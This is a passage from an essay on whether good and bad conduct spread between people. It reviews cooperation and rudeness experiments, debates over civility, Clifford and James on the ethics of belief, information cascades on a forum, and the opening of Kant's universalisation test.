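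*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), co-written by Fowler and Christakis, again shows the difference between good and bad conduct. In groups averaging 20 people, players chose each round whether to cooperate, which cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, or to defect, which cost and gave nothing. Players kept the same neighbours in some groups and had chances to drop neighbours and gain new ones in others.

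Across all the groups, a defector whose neighbours all cooperated had about three and a half times the odds of switching to cooperation as one whose neighbours all defected. A cooperator whose neighbours all defected had about 15 times the odds of switching to defection as one whose neighbours all cooperated. In the groups where people changed neighbours most freely, defection was contagious from the start, but cooperation became contagious only after about five rounds, when the network had settled. Jordan and colleagues thought that defectors in the early rounds switched to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours were doing. If so, reputation rather than example produced those early switches to cooperation.

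Jordan and colleagues measured only the influence of direct neighbours, so their results do not show whether conduct spreads two or three steps. Not every experiment shows that bad conduct has more influence than good. Suri and Watts found that people were as likely to give less in response to selfish neighbours as to give more in response to generous ones. On balance, the evidence still suggests that a lapse has more influence than a good example, at least among strangers whose only protection against exploitation is to stop cooperating.

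### Rudeness at work and online

Unlike selfishness in a game, rudeness can hurt people without costing them money. *Catching Rudeness Is Like Catching a Cold* (Foulk, Woolum and Erez, 2016) followed 90 graduate students who were practising negotiation with a series of partners. Students who rated one partner as rude were more likely to seem rude to their next partner, even if the two negotiations were a week apart, which is longer than any of the cooperation games lasted.

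Temperament could explain part of this, since an irritable student might both see rudeness in others and show it. So Foulk and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants watched a staged exchange that was either rude or polite. Those who saw the rude one were then quicker to recognise words connected with rudeness, and replied with more hostility to a slightly rude email. This suggests that people who have just witnessed rudeness are more likely to see it in ambiguous remarks and to respond with hostility. An insult on a forum could then make an innocent comment further down the page look like another insult.

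Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, studied the same process in online comments. They gave 667 people an easy or a hard quiz, which put them in a better or worse mood, and then asked them to comment on a news article. Some saw abusive comments at the top of the page and others neutral ones. After the easy quiz and neutral comments, about 35 per cent of the posts were abusive or otherwise disruptive. The hard quiz or the abusive comments alone raised this to about half, and the two together to 68 per cent.

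This is strong evidence that people respond to rudeness they can see, and the effect is large. Each participant commented only once, so the experiment does not show that the extra abuse led to more abuse in turn. A bad mood and a bad example had effects of similar size, so some of the resemblance among rude comments on a page may come from a shared cause, such as an infuriating article, rather than from people following each other's example.

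### Dishonesty and a retracted study

*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* makes the broader claim that dishonesty is contagious, and advises readers to write and sign a personal commitment to honesty. It supports this advice with a 2012 study by Lisa Shu and colleagues, who reported that people filled in a form more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty before completing it rather than after. The journal retracted the study in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment with a car insurance company. The study can't be used as evidence, so the advice needs other support.

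Shu and colleagues tested signatures, not the influence of one person's dishonesty on another's, so the retraction does not count against the claim that dishonesty spreads. But the public-goods games do not establish that claim. A player who gives nothing is selfish but deceives nobody. The other players can also see exactly what each person gave, whereas people can copy a lie only if they witness it or it later comes to light. In the second case, they also see what happens to the liar.

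### Tipping points

The experiments described so far measure the effects of a change in one person's conduct, but a committed minority may be able to do much more. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, formed online groups of 20 to 30 people and paid members when they and their partner for the round chose the same name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began insisting on a different one. Minorities smaller than about 25 per cent generally failed to change the group's choice, but when they reached about that size, the rest of the group adopted the new name.

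The one-quarter figure is a finding about conventions that people gain by sharing. Someone who meets enough people using the new name earns more by using it too. Suri and Watts point out that a public-goods game gives neighbours no such incentive to match each other, and they thought this might be why contributions did not spread beyond direct neighbours. Checking claims is more like contributing than like choosing a name, since a member who doesn't check saves ten minutes whatever the others do. Civility may lie somewhere in between, because a polite person in a rude group can look naive and a rude person in a polite group is likely to be shunned.

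The planted participants also never gave in, so a person who keeps to a norm for a while, sees no result and stops is not part of a committed minority like theirs. Joining such a minority has almost no effect for most people while it is below the tipping point, but a very large one for the person who brings it up to a quarter of the group. An average number of further acts does not show this difference.

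### What the results imply for r

In a public-goods game, r can stand for the number of extra tokens that others give because one person gave one more. Some of the estimates count a single step, so they measure r directly. Others count all the extra tokens in the whole chain. If T is that total, the chain formula gives r = T/(1 + T).

| Experiment | Extra tokens from others for each extra token | Implied r |
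|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, simple averages | 0.24, from one person | 0.24 |
| Liu and colleagues, adjusted for individual differences | 0.39, from one person | 0.39 |
| Fowler and Christakis, next round only | 0.57, from three people | 0.57 |
| Suri and Watts, whole game | 0.8 to 1.4, from twenty people | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Fowler and Christakis, whole game | 3, from twelve people | 0.75 |

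The last figure is the least certain. It includes 1.8 extra tokens that the first person's own partners gave over several rounds. If each of those tokens had the same effect in turn, r would be above 1. The nine people at the next step added only 1.2, though a longer game might have given them time to add more. The adjusted figures are also likely to be too high for practical purposes because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they describe how people would influence one another if their other differences did not interfere.

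In the threshold version of the forum example, with five members already careless, a sixth lapse does more harm than good once r is above about 0.38. The estimates of r from these games fall on both sides of that value, so the games can support either conclusion about that lapse, depending on which estimate one prefers.

Having 99 people see each post on a forum, instead of one or three, need not make r much higher. People seem to respond mainly to the average of what others do, and one member among 100 hardly changes that average. If everyone responds to the average at the same rate, the larger audience and the smaller influence on each member cancel out, and r equals that rate. The answers that Fischbacher and colleagues collected suggest a ceiling of about 0.5, because half the students raised their contributions by at most about one token for each token that others gave, and most of the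 rest did not raise theirs overall. If 40 per cent of the response comes from confusion about the game, as Katuščák and Miklánek's lowest estimate implies, the ceiling falls to about 0.3.

Players in these games also see what their partners gave, whereas careless claims on a forum often go unnoticed. If readers notice one in five, an r of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and a sixth lapse does almost no harm through its influence on others. The argument from influence is therefore much stronger for civility, where lapses are easy to see, than for careful thinking.

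The value of r may also differ between lapses and good examples. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, students initially gave a little over 4 tokens on average. The selfish computer gave about 3.5 tokens fewer, which lowered the students' next contribution by 1.6 tokens, or about 0.45 per token of difference. The generous computer gave nearly 5 tokens more, which raised it by half a token, or about 0.12 per token. On these figures, a visible lapse on the healthy forum would be wrong because of its influence, but a visible good deed would prompt few others.

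No estimate in the table reaches 1, the level needed for dishonesty to become general. Conduct did spread that fast in the naming game, but only after a quarter of the group had abandoned the old convention, and in a setting where everyone gained by agreeing.

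## Would it be good if everyone were civil?

If courtesy and rudeness spread from person to person even a little, it matters whether a group is better off when all its members are civil. Most people assume that the group is better off. Critics reply that general civility would leave injustices in place, or that people who call for civility rarely ask it of everyone.

### What civility is for

*The Virtue of Civility* (Calhoun 2000) defines civility as the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness. Someone can respect a neighbour without displaying that respect. *Civility* (Love 2017) discusses Calhoun's example of a man who carefully keeps off his neighbour's lawn while sarcastically announcing that he won't step on the precious grass.

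People can show respect only through signs that others recognise, so Calhoun thinks being civil means following whatever conventions one's society has for showing it, even if they are arbitrary. Kristjánsson (2023), in *Considerateness Differentiated*, compares such conventions to traffic lights. Stopping at red is not virtuous in itself, but once a society has settled on red, drivers ought to stop. Civility therefore depends more on general observance than careful thinking does. A forum member who checks a claim helps readers even if no one else checks, but thanking a critic shows no respect on a forum where everyone uses thanks sarcastically.

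Following the conventions can also be morally objectionable. Love imagines Mina, who lives under a dictator whose purge killed her family but whom most people revere. Guests in her country show respect for their hosts by blessing the dictator. Mina bows and thanks her hosts instead. On Calhoun's account she has not been civil, whatever she intended. Love treats the case as an objection to that account, but it is equally a reason to doubt that general civility is good in every society.

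Civility also eases contact between strangers. Ullmann-Margalit argues that considerateness is the minimum people owe one another in public, and that they acknowledge their common humanity by showing it. Kristjánsson adds that people need courtesy in almost every meeting at an office or a shop, whereas they seldom need courage. Because courtesy takes so little effort, the habit is worth having even if nobody else has it.

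Civility also serves to keep disagreement productive. *The Epistemic Value of Civil Disagreement* places it between a niceness that avoids argument and a ruthlessness that tramples on the other person. Suppose Jan and Jane disagree about immigration, and Jane rolls her eyes or calls Jan a bigot. Jan will probably either stop talking or defend her view simply because it is hers. Either way, they are less likely to learn what the other believes and why, or which of them is right. In 2017, students at Middlebury College in Vermont shouted down the conservative scholar Charles Murray. Some had concluded that he was anti-gay, although he supported same-sex marriage. They could have corrected that mistake without changing their minds about anything else.

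The evidence for this benefit is mostly everyday experience, along with research in which employees took criticism better from tactful supervisors. It fits the experiments in which people who had just witnessed rudeness responded with more hostility. But the research on supervisors is about people listening to someone with power over them, so it is poor evidence that powerful people listen to tactful subordinates, which critics of civility doubt.

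### Politeness and moral concern

Kristjánsson argues that people use the word "considerate" for three different virtues. One is agreeableness, or everyday courtesy, such as letting a traveller about to miss a plane go ahead in the security queue. It requires no particular feeling for the traveller. Another is the practical wisdom to weigh conflicting moral demands. His example is telling a friend with low self-esteem, who has asked about her awful new dress, that it is very unusual and that she will really stand out.

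The remaining virtue is a moral concern for a particular person. At a businessman's seventieth birthday party, one guest after another praises the son who is taking over the company, and nobody mentions his brother. This pains Kristjánsson, so he gives a speech that dwells on the brother's achievements.

All the earlier speakers at the party were polite, and if every guest had stayed polite, the son would have remained neglected. A society can therefore be generally agreeable and still generally fail to show moral concern, and critics of civility often have such a society in mind.

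The reply about the dress is harder to generalise. It may be kind on one occasion, but if friends always answered like this, nobody could learn from a friend whether a dress looked good. The benefit of tact in this case depends on other people usually being frank.

### Who has to be civil?

John Stuart Mill argued in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), that people demanded moderation mainly from those who attacked the prevailing opinion. Invective against an unpopular view was likely to win praise for honest zeal. Yet he believed that invective did most harm to unpopular views, because it deterred people from holding them or listening to those who did. Dissenters could not reply in kind, since they got a hearing only by being carefully moderate and lost ground whenever they lapsed. Mill concluded that if a society had to choose, it had much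 more need to discourage offensive attacks on unbelief than on religion.

The majority has an advantage simply because it is larger. Suppose that 90 of the forum's 100 members hold the prevailing view on some question, ten dissent, and every member insults someone on the other side once a week. Each dissenter then receives nine insults a week, while each member of the majority receives one every nine weeks. If a moderator stops only the dissenters' insults, ten of the 100 weekly insults disappear, but each dissenter still receives nine. Stopping everybody's insults helps each dissenter far more than it helps each member of the majority.

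Later critics argue that demands for civility have silenced justified complaints. Barnett (2024), in *Beyond Civility & Incivility*, points out that defenders of slavery in the United States dismissed the abolitionists' arguments as uncivil, and that a century later opponents of the civil rights movement used the phrase "law and order" against peaceful protesters. Barnett also thinks the word's many meanings make a double standard easy to hide, because people can call an opponent uncivil for being impolite and excuse their own side's rudeness as a reasonable response to injustice.

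The communication scholars Nina Lozano-Reich and Dana Cloud argue that rules of civility keep people without power from acting in ways that would force the powerful to pay attention. *The Epistemic Value of Civil Disagreement* tries to answer this argument. The objection would apply even if everyone obeyed the rules, because the powerful have votes, money and officials on their side and can politely ignore a complaint, while those who complain may have little except the ability to make a scene.

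In *The Aptness of Anger*, Amia Srinivasan challenges the common objection that anger at injustice is counterproductive, arguing that anger may be a fitting response to a wrong even when it makes the wrong harder to end. Victims then have to choose between the fitting response and the useful one, and Srinivasan regards this conflict as a further injustice to them. Someone who justifies civility by its effects can count the victims' frustration as a bad effect, but cannot easily accept that victims have a reason to express anger because it is fitting, whatever the results.

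A different complaint is that civility distracts people from more important matters. In *The Case Against "Civility"*, a review of two books that called for more civility, Kennedy (1998) argued that liberals needed to deal with the substance of controversies instead. He also doubted that civility was in crisis. In one of the books, the legal scholar Stephen Carter disclaimed nostalgia, but his claim that incivility was getting worse still assumed that the past was more civil.

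### Replies to the critics

Much of this criticism concerns civility that one side demands of the other. Mill said he would have had more sympathy with a ban on invective if anyone had proposed applying it equally to both sides. He wanted public opinion, but not the law, to condemn malice and lack of candour in anyone, including people whose side was right. Slaveholders who complained about the abolitionists' manners did not treat other people with respect themselves.

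If everyone had shown everyone else respect, there would have been no slavery to protest against. This is a good reason to wish everyone were civil. But it concerns a society without the injustice, so it gives little guidance to someone deciding how to protest in a society that has it.

Another reply is that civility limits the manner of criticism, not its content. Love holds that we owe civility to people, not to their ideas, so a civil person may call a belief false or immoral and argue hard against it. *The Epistemic Value of Civil Disagreement* adds that a civil person can admit to being angry, and that sit-ins and picket lines are civil as long as the protesters respect their opponents' worth.

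This answers the charge that civility forbids confrontation, but it is less helpful to protesters whose opponents decide what counts as civil. Mill noticed that people take offence at any attack they find hard to answer, especially if the attacker shows strong feeling. As a remedy, speakers could ask whether they could defend their conduct in good faith as consistent with the other person's worth. But a speaker who relies on this test may still give offence, and people who insult others usually think they have a good defence.

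Some defenders of rudeness think it can shock people out of moral ignorance. The philosopher Amy Olberding doubts this, because someone bad enough to need the shock is unlikely to take it well and will probably return the insult. Her argument is convincing about the person insulted, but it doesn't settle whether rudeness can bring a neglected cause to the attention of onlookers, who have less reason to feel defensive.

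### Three rules of politeness

Whether general civility would be good also depends on which rule everyone follows, a problem that arises whenever we ask "What if everyone did that?" If everyone followed the simple rule "be polite", strangers would get on more easily and nobody would have to endure insults. But if being polite means never giving offence, people would also withhold criticism. A forum member who noticed a wrong figure might leave it uncorrected, and other members might go on believing it.

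The rule "be polite whatever is done to you" seems more demanding, yet if everyone followed it, nobody would have any rudeness to put up with. It has drawbacks when some people break it, or commit other wrongs while remaining polite. A few rude people could insult the rest without hearing a sharp word in return, much as would-be murderers would benefit in Ewing's example of partial non-violence. Officials who politely denied a group the vote would meet only polite objections. Universal politeness of this kind would be good in a fair society but could help preserve an unfair one.

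The rule "Be polite unless rudeness is the only way to be heard" seems to avoid both problems. Schubert and colleagues remark that setting off a fire alarm is a violent way to get attention, but a considerate one if there is a fire. If everyone applied the rule correctly, rudeness would be rare and a reliable sign that somebody had been unfairly ignored.

But people judge their own cases, and many who have had a fair hearing feel that nobody listened. Suppose that five of the forum's members have no other way to be heard, and another 30 sincerely but wrongly believe the same of themselves. If all 35 are rude, only one in seven has a good excuse, and readers have little reason to listen to any of them. Schubert and colleagues note that inconsiderate acts attract attention when they are unusual, so they would lose this benefit if many people claimed the exception. They guess that effective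 altruists will rarely find such acts worth the indirect harm.

The exception would work better if other people could check whether it applied. For example, it could require the person to have first raised the matter politely and received no answer. Peaceful civil rights protesters would have easily met that condition.

### Withdrawing friendliness from people who behave badly

Rudeness can also be a penalty. Under common-sense morality, people who behave badly often lose their claim to considerate treatment. Schubert and colleagues think this can be a good reason to withdraw friendliness, respectfulness and cooperativeness, but not intellectual honesty or integrity. They advise anyone who does this to state the reason openly, which strengthens the incentive to behave better and limits the damage to reputation and trust.

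Barnett describes a case from 2018, when the owner of the Red Hen restaurant in Virginia asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the White House press secretary, to leave. Several of the staff were gay or transgender and objected to Sanders's defence of President Trump's policies. The owner spoke to Sanders in private, explained the reasons and offered not to charge for the food. Although the owner withdrew cooperation with very little rudeness, most commentators called it uncivil, and within days the president had joined a national argument about it. Even a mild penalty may draw in people who were not originally involved.

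Philosophers disagree about how far such penalties may go. Calhoun argues that people need not respond civilly to a view once their society has reached a consensus that it is intolerable. Love replies that societies make mistakes, and that people who want to correct them need to be able to talk to those who disagree. Love thinks incivility is never justified, because a person's worth does not depend on what they believe or do. This position rules out withdrawing respect but leaves room for refusing favours or company.

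Refusing someone's company also seems to have better effects than insulting them. Both penalise bad behaviour, but an insult is more likely to provoke another. If two people always answer rudeness with rudeness, a single misunderstanding can start a lasting quarrel. If they misread one polite remark in 20 as rude, there is a better than even chance that one of them will have taken offence at nothing by the fourteenth remark. Someone who says why they are being cold gives the other person a chance to explain.

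Honesty differs from friendliness partly in what onlookers infer from it. Schubert and colleagues argue that people take dishonesty as evidence of how someone behaves in general, whereas friendliness has more to do with a particular relationship. If someone is cold to a bully, other people have little reason to expect coldness themselves, but if he lies to the bully, he shows that he is willing to deceive whenever it seems justified, and nobody else can be sure he will never think it justified to deceive them.

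A penalty discourages bad behaviour only if the offender knows about it, but a lie works only while the offender does not recognise it. In many disputes, each side thinks the other has behaved badly. If everyone then stopped being friendly, arguments would be chilly but people could still learn from one another's evidence, whereas if everyone felt free to mislead, nobody could trust the evidence in any serious dispute. The harm would also reach people outside the quarrel, since a forum member who posts a false figure to embarrass a rude opponent also misleads the other 98 readers.

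## How does careless thinking harm other people?

A forum member who posts a false figure in good faith misleads as many readers as one who posts it to win an argument. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that sincerity does not excuse a careless belief. He imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner had heard doubts that it was seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He told himself that the ship had survived many storms, trusted in Providence, and came to believe sincerely that it was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

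Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the deaths because his evidence gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. He would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, since the wrong lay in how he came to believe it. Another of Clifford's examples is closer to what happens on a forum. Campaigners on an island publicly accused the members of a religion of stealing children, and a commission found the accused innocent. The campaigners had sincerely believed the accusations, but a fair inquiry would easily have shown them that they were false.

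These examples involve lives and reputations, but Clifford thought it "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence," even on trivial matters. His main reason was that no belief is a private matter, because people inherit their ideas from one another and pass them on. Even a villager who rarely speaks in the alehouse may help to keep a superstition alive. Each ill-founded belief also makes the next one easier to accept. Clifford compared this to a theft whose victim may never miss the money, but which still harms society by making the thief dishonest.

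One careless person does not make a society careless, however, so Clifford needs the habit to spread. He gave no evidence that it does, and readers can't easily imitate carelessness that they don't notice. His other argument does not depend on imitation. People take less trouble to tell the truth to someone who doesn't care about it, so careless listeners encourage liars. Suppose a liar posts ten false claims on the forum. If readers check one claim in 20, the liar has a 60 per cent chance of getting away with all ten. If they check every second claim, the chance is about one in 1,000. Any one reader changes these odds only slightly, but the argument explains why people who never post also have a part in keeping a forum honest.

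A reviewer in The Spectator objected in January 1877 that Clifford's shipowner example was unfair. The reviewer thought the owner's belief was wicked because he stood to gain from it, whereas a friend who sailed on the ship out of trust in him would have made a generous mistake. The reviewer also pointed out that Columbus set out because he believed, on poor evidence, that the earth was smaller and Asia wider than they are. But we remember Columbus because he found land, which weakens the example. Clifford also allowed people to act on a probability without believing it, and a captain could set sail on that basis.

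### Trust and trustworthiness

John Stuart Mill had already made a similar argument about what people say. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that any departure from the truth, "even unintentional", helps to weaken the trustworthiness of human assertion. He thought social well-being depended on that trustworthiness more than on almost anything else, so someone who lies for a small convenience acts like an enemy of mankind. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill, but wanted people to define their limits so that they would not spread.

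Mill's argument applies to carelessness as well as lying because he included unintentional departures from the truth. Trustworthiness, or how often people's claims are true, differs from trust, or how often others believe them. A wrong figure that nobody detects lowers trustworthiness but not trust, so readers rely on the forum more than they should. If someone does detect it, trust falls, and some of the harm falls on members who had checked their own claims.

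Mill assumed that each untruth does a little damage, just as each check does a little good in the steady version of the forum example. That is plausible for trustworthiness, since one more false claim in 100 makes the average claim slightly less reliable, but less plausible for trust, which may hardly change until there is a scandal.

### James's reply to Clifford

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), objected that Clifford treated avoiding error as more important than finding the truth. People who wait for proof before believing anything will miss many truths. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets hurt.

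James defended a right to believe ahead of the evidence only when the evidence cannot settle the question and the person faces what he called a genuine option, an unavoidable choice between two beliefs that both seem possible to the person, with a great deal at stake. He mainly had religious faith in mind. He also described beliefs that help make themselves true. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before others join in. If the passengers all believed that the others would resist with them, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

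This is a good objection to the words "always, everywhere", but it leaves most of Clifford's case about harm to others intact. Someone who vaguely remembers that a drug halves the risk of stroke isn't forced to either assert or deny it, because they can look it up, say that they are unsure, or say nothing. James agreed that people should wait for the evidence when nothing forces them to decide, which he thought was almost always the case in science. He also spoke of a right to choose one's own form of risk when one's stake is large enough, but a member who posts an unchecked figure is choosing a risk for 99 other people.

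James's train example is harder for Clifford, though a passenger who thinks others are fairly likely to help can stand up without being convinced that they will. The University of Colorado's *Faith, Rationality, and the Ethics of Belief*, an outline for a philosophy course, prefers David Hume's rule that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. This rule avoids the question of how much evidence is sufficient. It also weakens James's argument, because people can give a proposition some credence without accepting or rejecting it.

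James was right, though, that cooperation requires people to trust one another before they have much proof, and someone who demanded evidence for every remark would be unpleasant to be around.

### How a group loses evidence

Clifford and Mill described harm done by people who believe or say things without good reason. A group can also go wrong when everyone reasons well but shares only their conclusions.

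Suppose the forum's members want to know which of two drugs, A and B, is better at preventing strokes. At first, each drug is equally likely to be the better one. Each member has read a different study, and each study has a two in three chance of pointing to the better drug. The members post in turn, naming only the drug they now think is better. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own study.

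Ann's and Ben's studies both favour A, so they both name A. Everyone can work out which option their studies favoured, because Ben would have named B if his study had favoured it. Two studies both favour A with probability 4/9 if A is better, and 1/9 if B is better. The odds that A is better are therefore 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5.

Clara's study favours B. This halves the odds of A to 2 to 1, so the probability of A is still 2/3, and she names A. Dan's study also favours B. He learns nothing from Clara's post, since she would have named A whatever her study showed. He is therefore in the same position as she was and names A too, as does everyone after him. Readers see a hundred posts for A, but those posts reflect only two studies. If everyone had named what their own study favoured, Dan would have known of two studies on each side and put the probability of A at 1/2.

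Economists call this an information cascade. If Ann and Ben disagree, their studies cancel out and the next two members are in the position Ann and Ben were in, so sooner or later a cascade starts. It leads members to the better drug four times in five. If the members had pooled their 100 studies, they would have chosen the wrong drug only about three times in 10,000.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review the theory in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. In their version, members toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and the cascade is right only five times in seven, hardly better than a person with one study and no forum. They cite research in which transplant patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. They also describe an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where the junior judges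 voted first so that they could not simply follow their seniors.

Clara did nothing that Clifford would condemn, because her belief fitted her evidence exactly, but she did not report that evidence. Writing "A still looks better on balance, but the study I read favoured B" would have taken her a few seconds and given Dan the benefit of her study. Stating her exact confidence would also have been enough. After two posts for A, Clara should be 2/3 confident in A if her study favoured B and 8/9 confident if it favoured A, so Dan could have worked out which result she had seen. Naming the study is better in practice, because it also shows when several people are relying on the same one.

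Careless thinking makes cascades worse. Suppose Ann and Ben had read nothing and both guessed A. Clara sets aside her own study because she assumes they had read something, and everyone after her does the same. The other 98 members are then no more likely to be right than if they had tossed a coin, although each would have been right two times in three by relying on their own study. It is easy to repeat an unchecked claim without meaning any harm, but doing so early in a discussion can mislead many people.

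### Do people really follow the crowd?

People join cascades less readily than the theory predicts. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, describe laboratory experiments that used two urns of coloured balls in place of the drugs. In one experiment, when a participant's own draw conflicted with the total evidence, 26 per cent of guesses followed the draw. In another, professional traders who could have started a cascade followed their own signal 51 per cent of the time, while students did so 39 per cent of the time. The traders earned about as much as the students and avoided more of the cascades that led to the wrong answer.

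Rich and Liu simulated what happens to a group of ten when the member in Clara's position goes by her own evidence instead of the balance of evidence.

| Place in the order | Right if Clara goes by all the evidence | Right if Clara goes by her own |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 67% | 67% |
| Third (Clara) | 74% | 67% |
| Fourth | 74% | 74% |
| Fifth and sixth | 77% | 79% |
| Seventh and eighth | 79% | 81% |
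| Ninth and tenth | 79% | 82% |

Clara loses seven percentage points and the later members gain 14 between them. If the group plays many rounds and members take turns going third, everyone does better when the third member follows their own evidence, but each does better still by leaving that to others. Rich and Liu therefore treat the cascade as a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. They doubt explanations in which groups succeed because their members are irrational, since it would be a strange coincidence if people's mistakes regularly helped everyone else. They suggest that independent thinkers may be cooperating, and may have the same sorts of reasons to do so as people have elsewhere.

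The dilemma is severe only because participants could give just a one-word answer. On a forum, Clara can answer A and also report a study that favours B, so she can help the others without making her own answer less accurate. This takes a little time, and she may feel embarrassed about disagreeing with the majority. For an act consequentialist, that is a strong case for reporting evidence, even if nobody imitates her.

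### When a group gains from stubborn members

Philosophers of science have found other ways in which the best method for one person can be bad for a group, and the reverse. Suppose the usual treatment for a disease cures half of patients. A new one cures two-thirds, but nobody knows this yet. A doctor gives the new treatment to three patients and abandons it if fewer than two recover, which will happen about 26 per cent of the time. If all the other doctors then follow the first, nobody uses the treatment any more, so nobody discovers the mistake. If three doctors each insist on trying it on three patients of their own, the chance that they all abandon it is less than 2 per cent.

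The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in models of scientific communities. Groups that shared less information could do better, because their members kept trying different approaches for longer. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor questioned how general this result was. Stubbornness also harms the doctors' patients when the new treatment is worse.

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, proved that individual success doesn't guarantee group success, or vice versa. They imagined a psychologist choosing which theory of human concepts to test. At the nth stage of her career, she picks a theory at random with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests the one that has done best so far. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, she never stops exploring, and in the long run she almost always tests the best theory. Now suppose she explores less when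 colleagues are also producing evidence, so that in a group of three she picks at random with probability only 1/n³. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is only about 1.2, so she will pick a theory at random about once in her life. If her colleagues reason as she does, the group may permanently settle on an inferior theory.

They also described researchers who each have a favourite theory. These researchers test their favourite now and then, and otherwise test whichever theory has done best so far. A researcher working alone can get stuck on a worse theory, because they never try anyone else's favourite. But if every theory has at least one champion and the champions share their results, the group eventually finds the best theory. This is one argument for a division of labour in science, with people working on different approaches even when most agree about which is the most promising.

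The champions in this model are stubborn about what to investigate, but they report every result to their colleagues, including the failures, so the model does not justify careless thinking. Someone who believes that a theory will probably fail can still think it worth testing. James made a similar point when he wrote that the most useful investigator is eager for one side to win and equally nervous about being deceived. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues proved that if a method leads a person to the best theory whatever their colleagues do, it works when everyone uses it. Conflict between the individual and the group arises only with methods whose success depends on who else is in the group.

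Stubbornness and independence also differ from refusing to listen. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, modelled scientists who want to act as their neighbours do. Conformity generally made them less likely to choose well, although in a few networks it helped by making disagreement last longer.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that published claims about how drugs affect genes were much less likely to hold up when they came from centralised communities, because the experiments behind them were not independent. These communities may also differ from others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a contest for 733 programmers in which those who could not communicate tried a much wider range of approaches than those who could. But variety is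 useful to a group only if its members eventually compare results.

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a simulation of researchers choosing between two old theories of fire. On the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance and so things should lose mass, while on the oxygen theory they take up oxygen and gain mass. Eight simulated researchers observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and another eight observed its change in mass. When the two groups exchanged only their predictions under each theory, those who observed the gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also told one another how strongly their evidence supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. A bare conclusion was not enough in Clara's case, and in this simulation predictions were not enough without a judgment about which theory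 the evidence supported. The researchers were simple computer models, so the result is suggestive at most.

### When is it harmless to rely on other people's checking?

Nobody can check everything. Clifford told the busy man who has no time to study a question that "he should have no time to believe", but he also denied that his rule would cut people off from knowledge that others had tested. Levy (2022) argues in *Do your own research!* that laypeople who research expert topics for themselves are likely to end up knowing less, and that accepting what experts say is a far more reliable way to reach the truth. On this view, a forum member who spends an evening on vaccine statistics and announces a discovery may do more harm than one who repeats the official advice.

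But relying on others can also be free-riding. Dunn's *Epistemic Free Riding* uses the term for cases in which each member of a group does best to believe one thing, although the group does worse if they all believe it. Clara's position is an example, and the problem gets worse if reading a study takes effort. Once Ann and Ben have named A, Clara will name A whatever she reads, so she has no selfish reason to read anything. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people in such models eventually stop gathering evidence. The group then loses the evidence in studies that nobody read, as well as in those that people read but didn't mention.

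The harm done by one member who doesn't check depends on how many others do. If each check is right two times in three, the majority verdict of three independent checks is right 74 per cent of the time. Five checks raise this to 79 per cent, seven to 83 and nine to 86. Each extra pair adds less than the one before, so a member who leaves the work to 50 others does the group almost no harm. But if only two people have checked, one more check is valuable. Members often can't tell how many others have checked.

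Relying on others is therefore harmless when enough people have checked the claim independently, and the person relying on them has no contrary evidence to withhold and makes clear that they are repeating the claim. Someone who writes "I haven't looked at this myself, but the trial Ann links to found 10 per cent" adds no evidence, but careful readers won't mistake the comment for a second check. If the same person gave the figure without those words, it would look like one. Whether relying on Ann's work is unfair to her is a separate question.

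Even a novice's checking may help others in the long run. Winokur argues in *Inquiring for yourself for others* that people who inquire for themselves can benefit others by improving their own skills and habits of inquiry. If a forum's members had never checked anything, they would also find it hard to tell good checkers from bad ones.

Checking often does little for the person who does it, so groups have to encourage it. Graham (2014) argues in *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* that some norms of belief are social norms, which people maintain partly by criticising those who believe things on poor evidence. An article in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2015) discusses the philosopher Dogramaci's idea that such criticism spreads good ways of forming beliefs through a community, until its members can trust what they tell one another. Critics replied that this leaves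 a free-rider problem. Criticism can discourage only the carelessness that people notice, so it works better on a forum where members routinely ask for sources than on one where they wait for mistakes to come to light.

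## When does "What if everyone did that?" show that an act is wrong?

A forum member who is sure that nobody will notice a careless post has no criticism to fear, but can still ask "What if everyone did that?" If the member also knows that hardly anyone else will post carelessly, the question can guide them only if there is some reason to care about a collapse of the forum that will not happen.

### Kant's test

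The German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could will to become universal laws. A maxim is the personal policy behind an act, with the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* sets out the test in four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which, by a law of nature, everyone acts on it.
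3. Ask whether you can even conceive of acting on the maxim in that world.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to do so.

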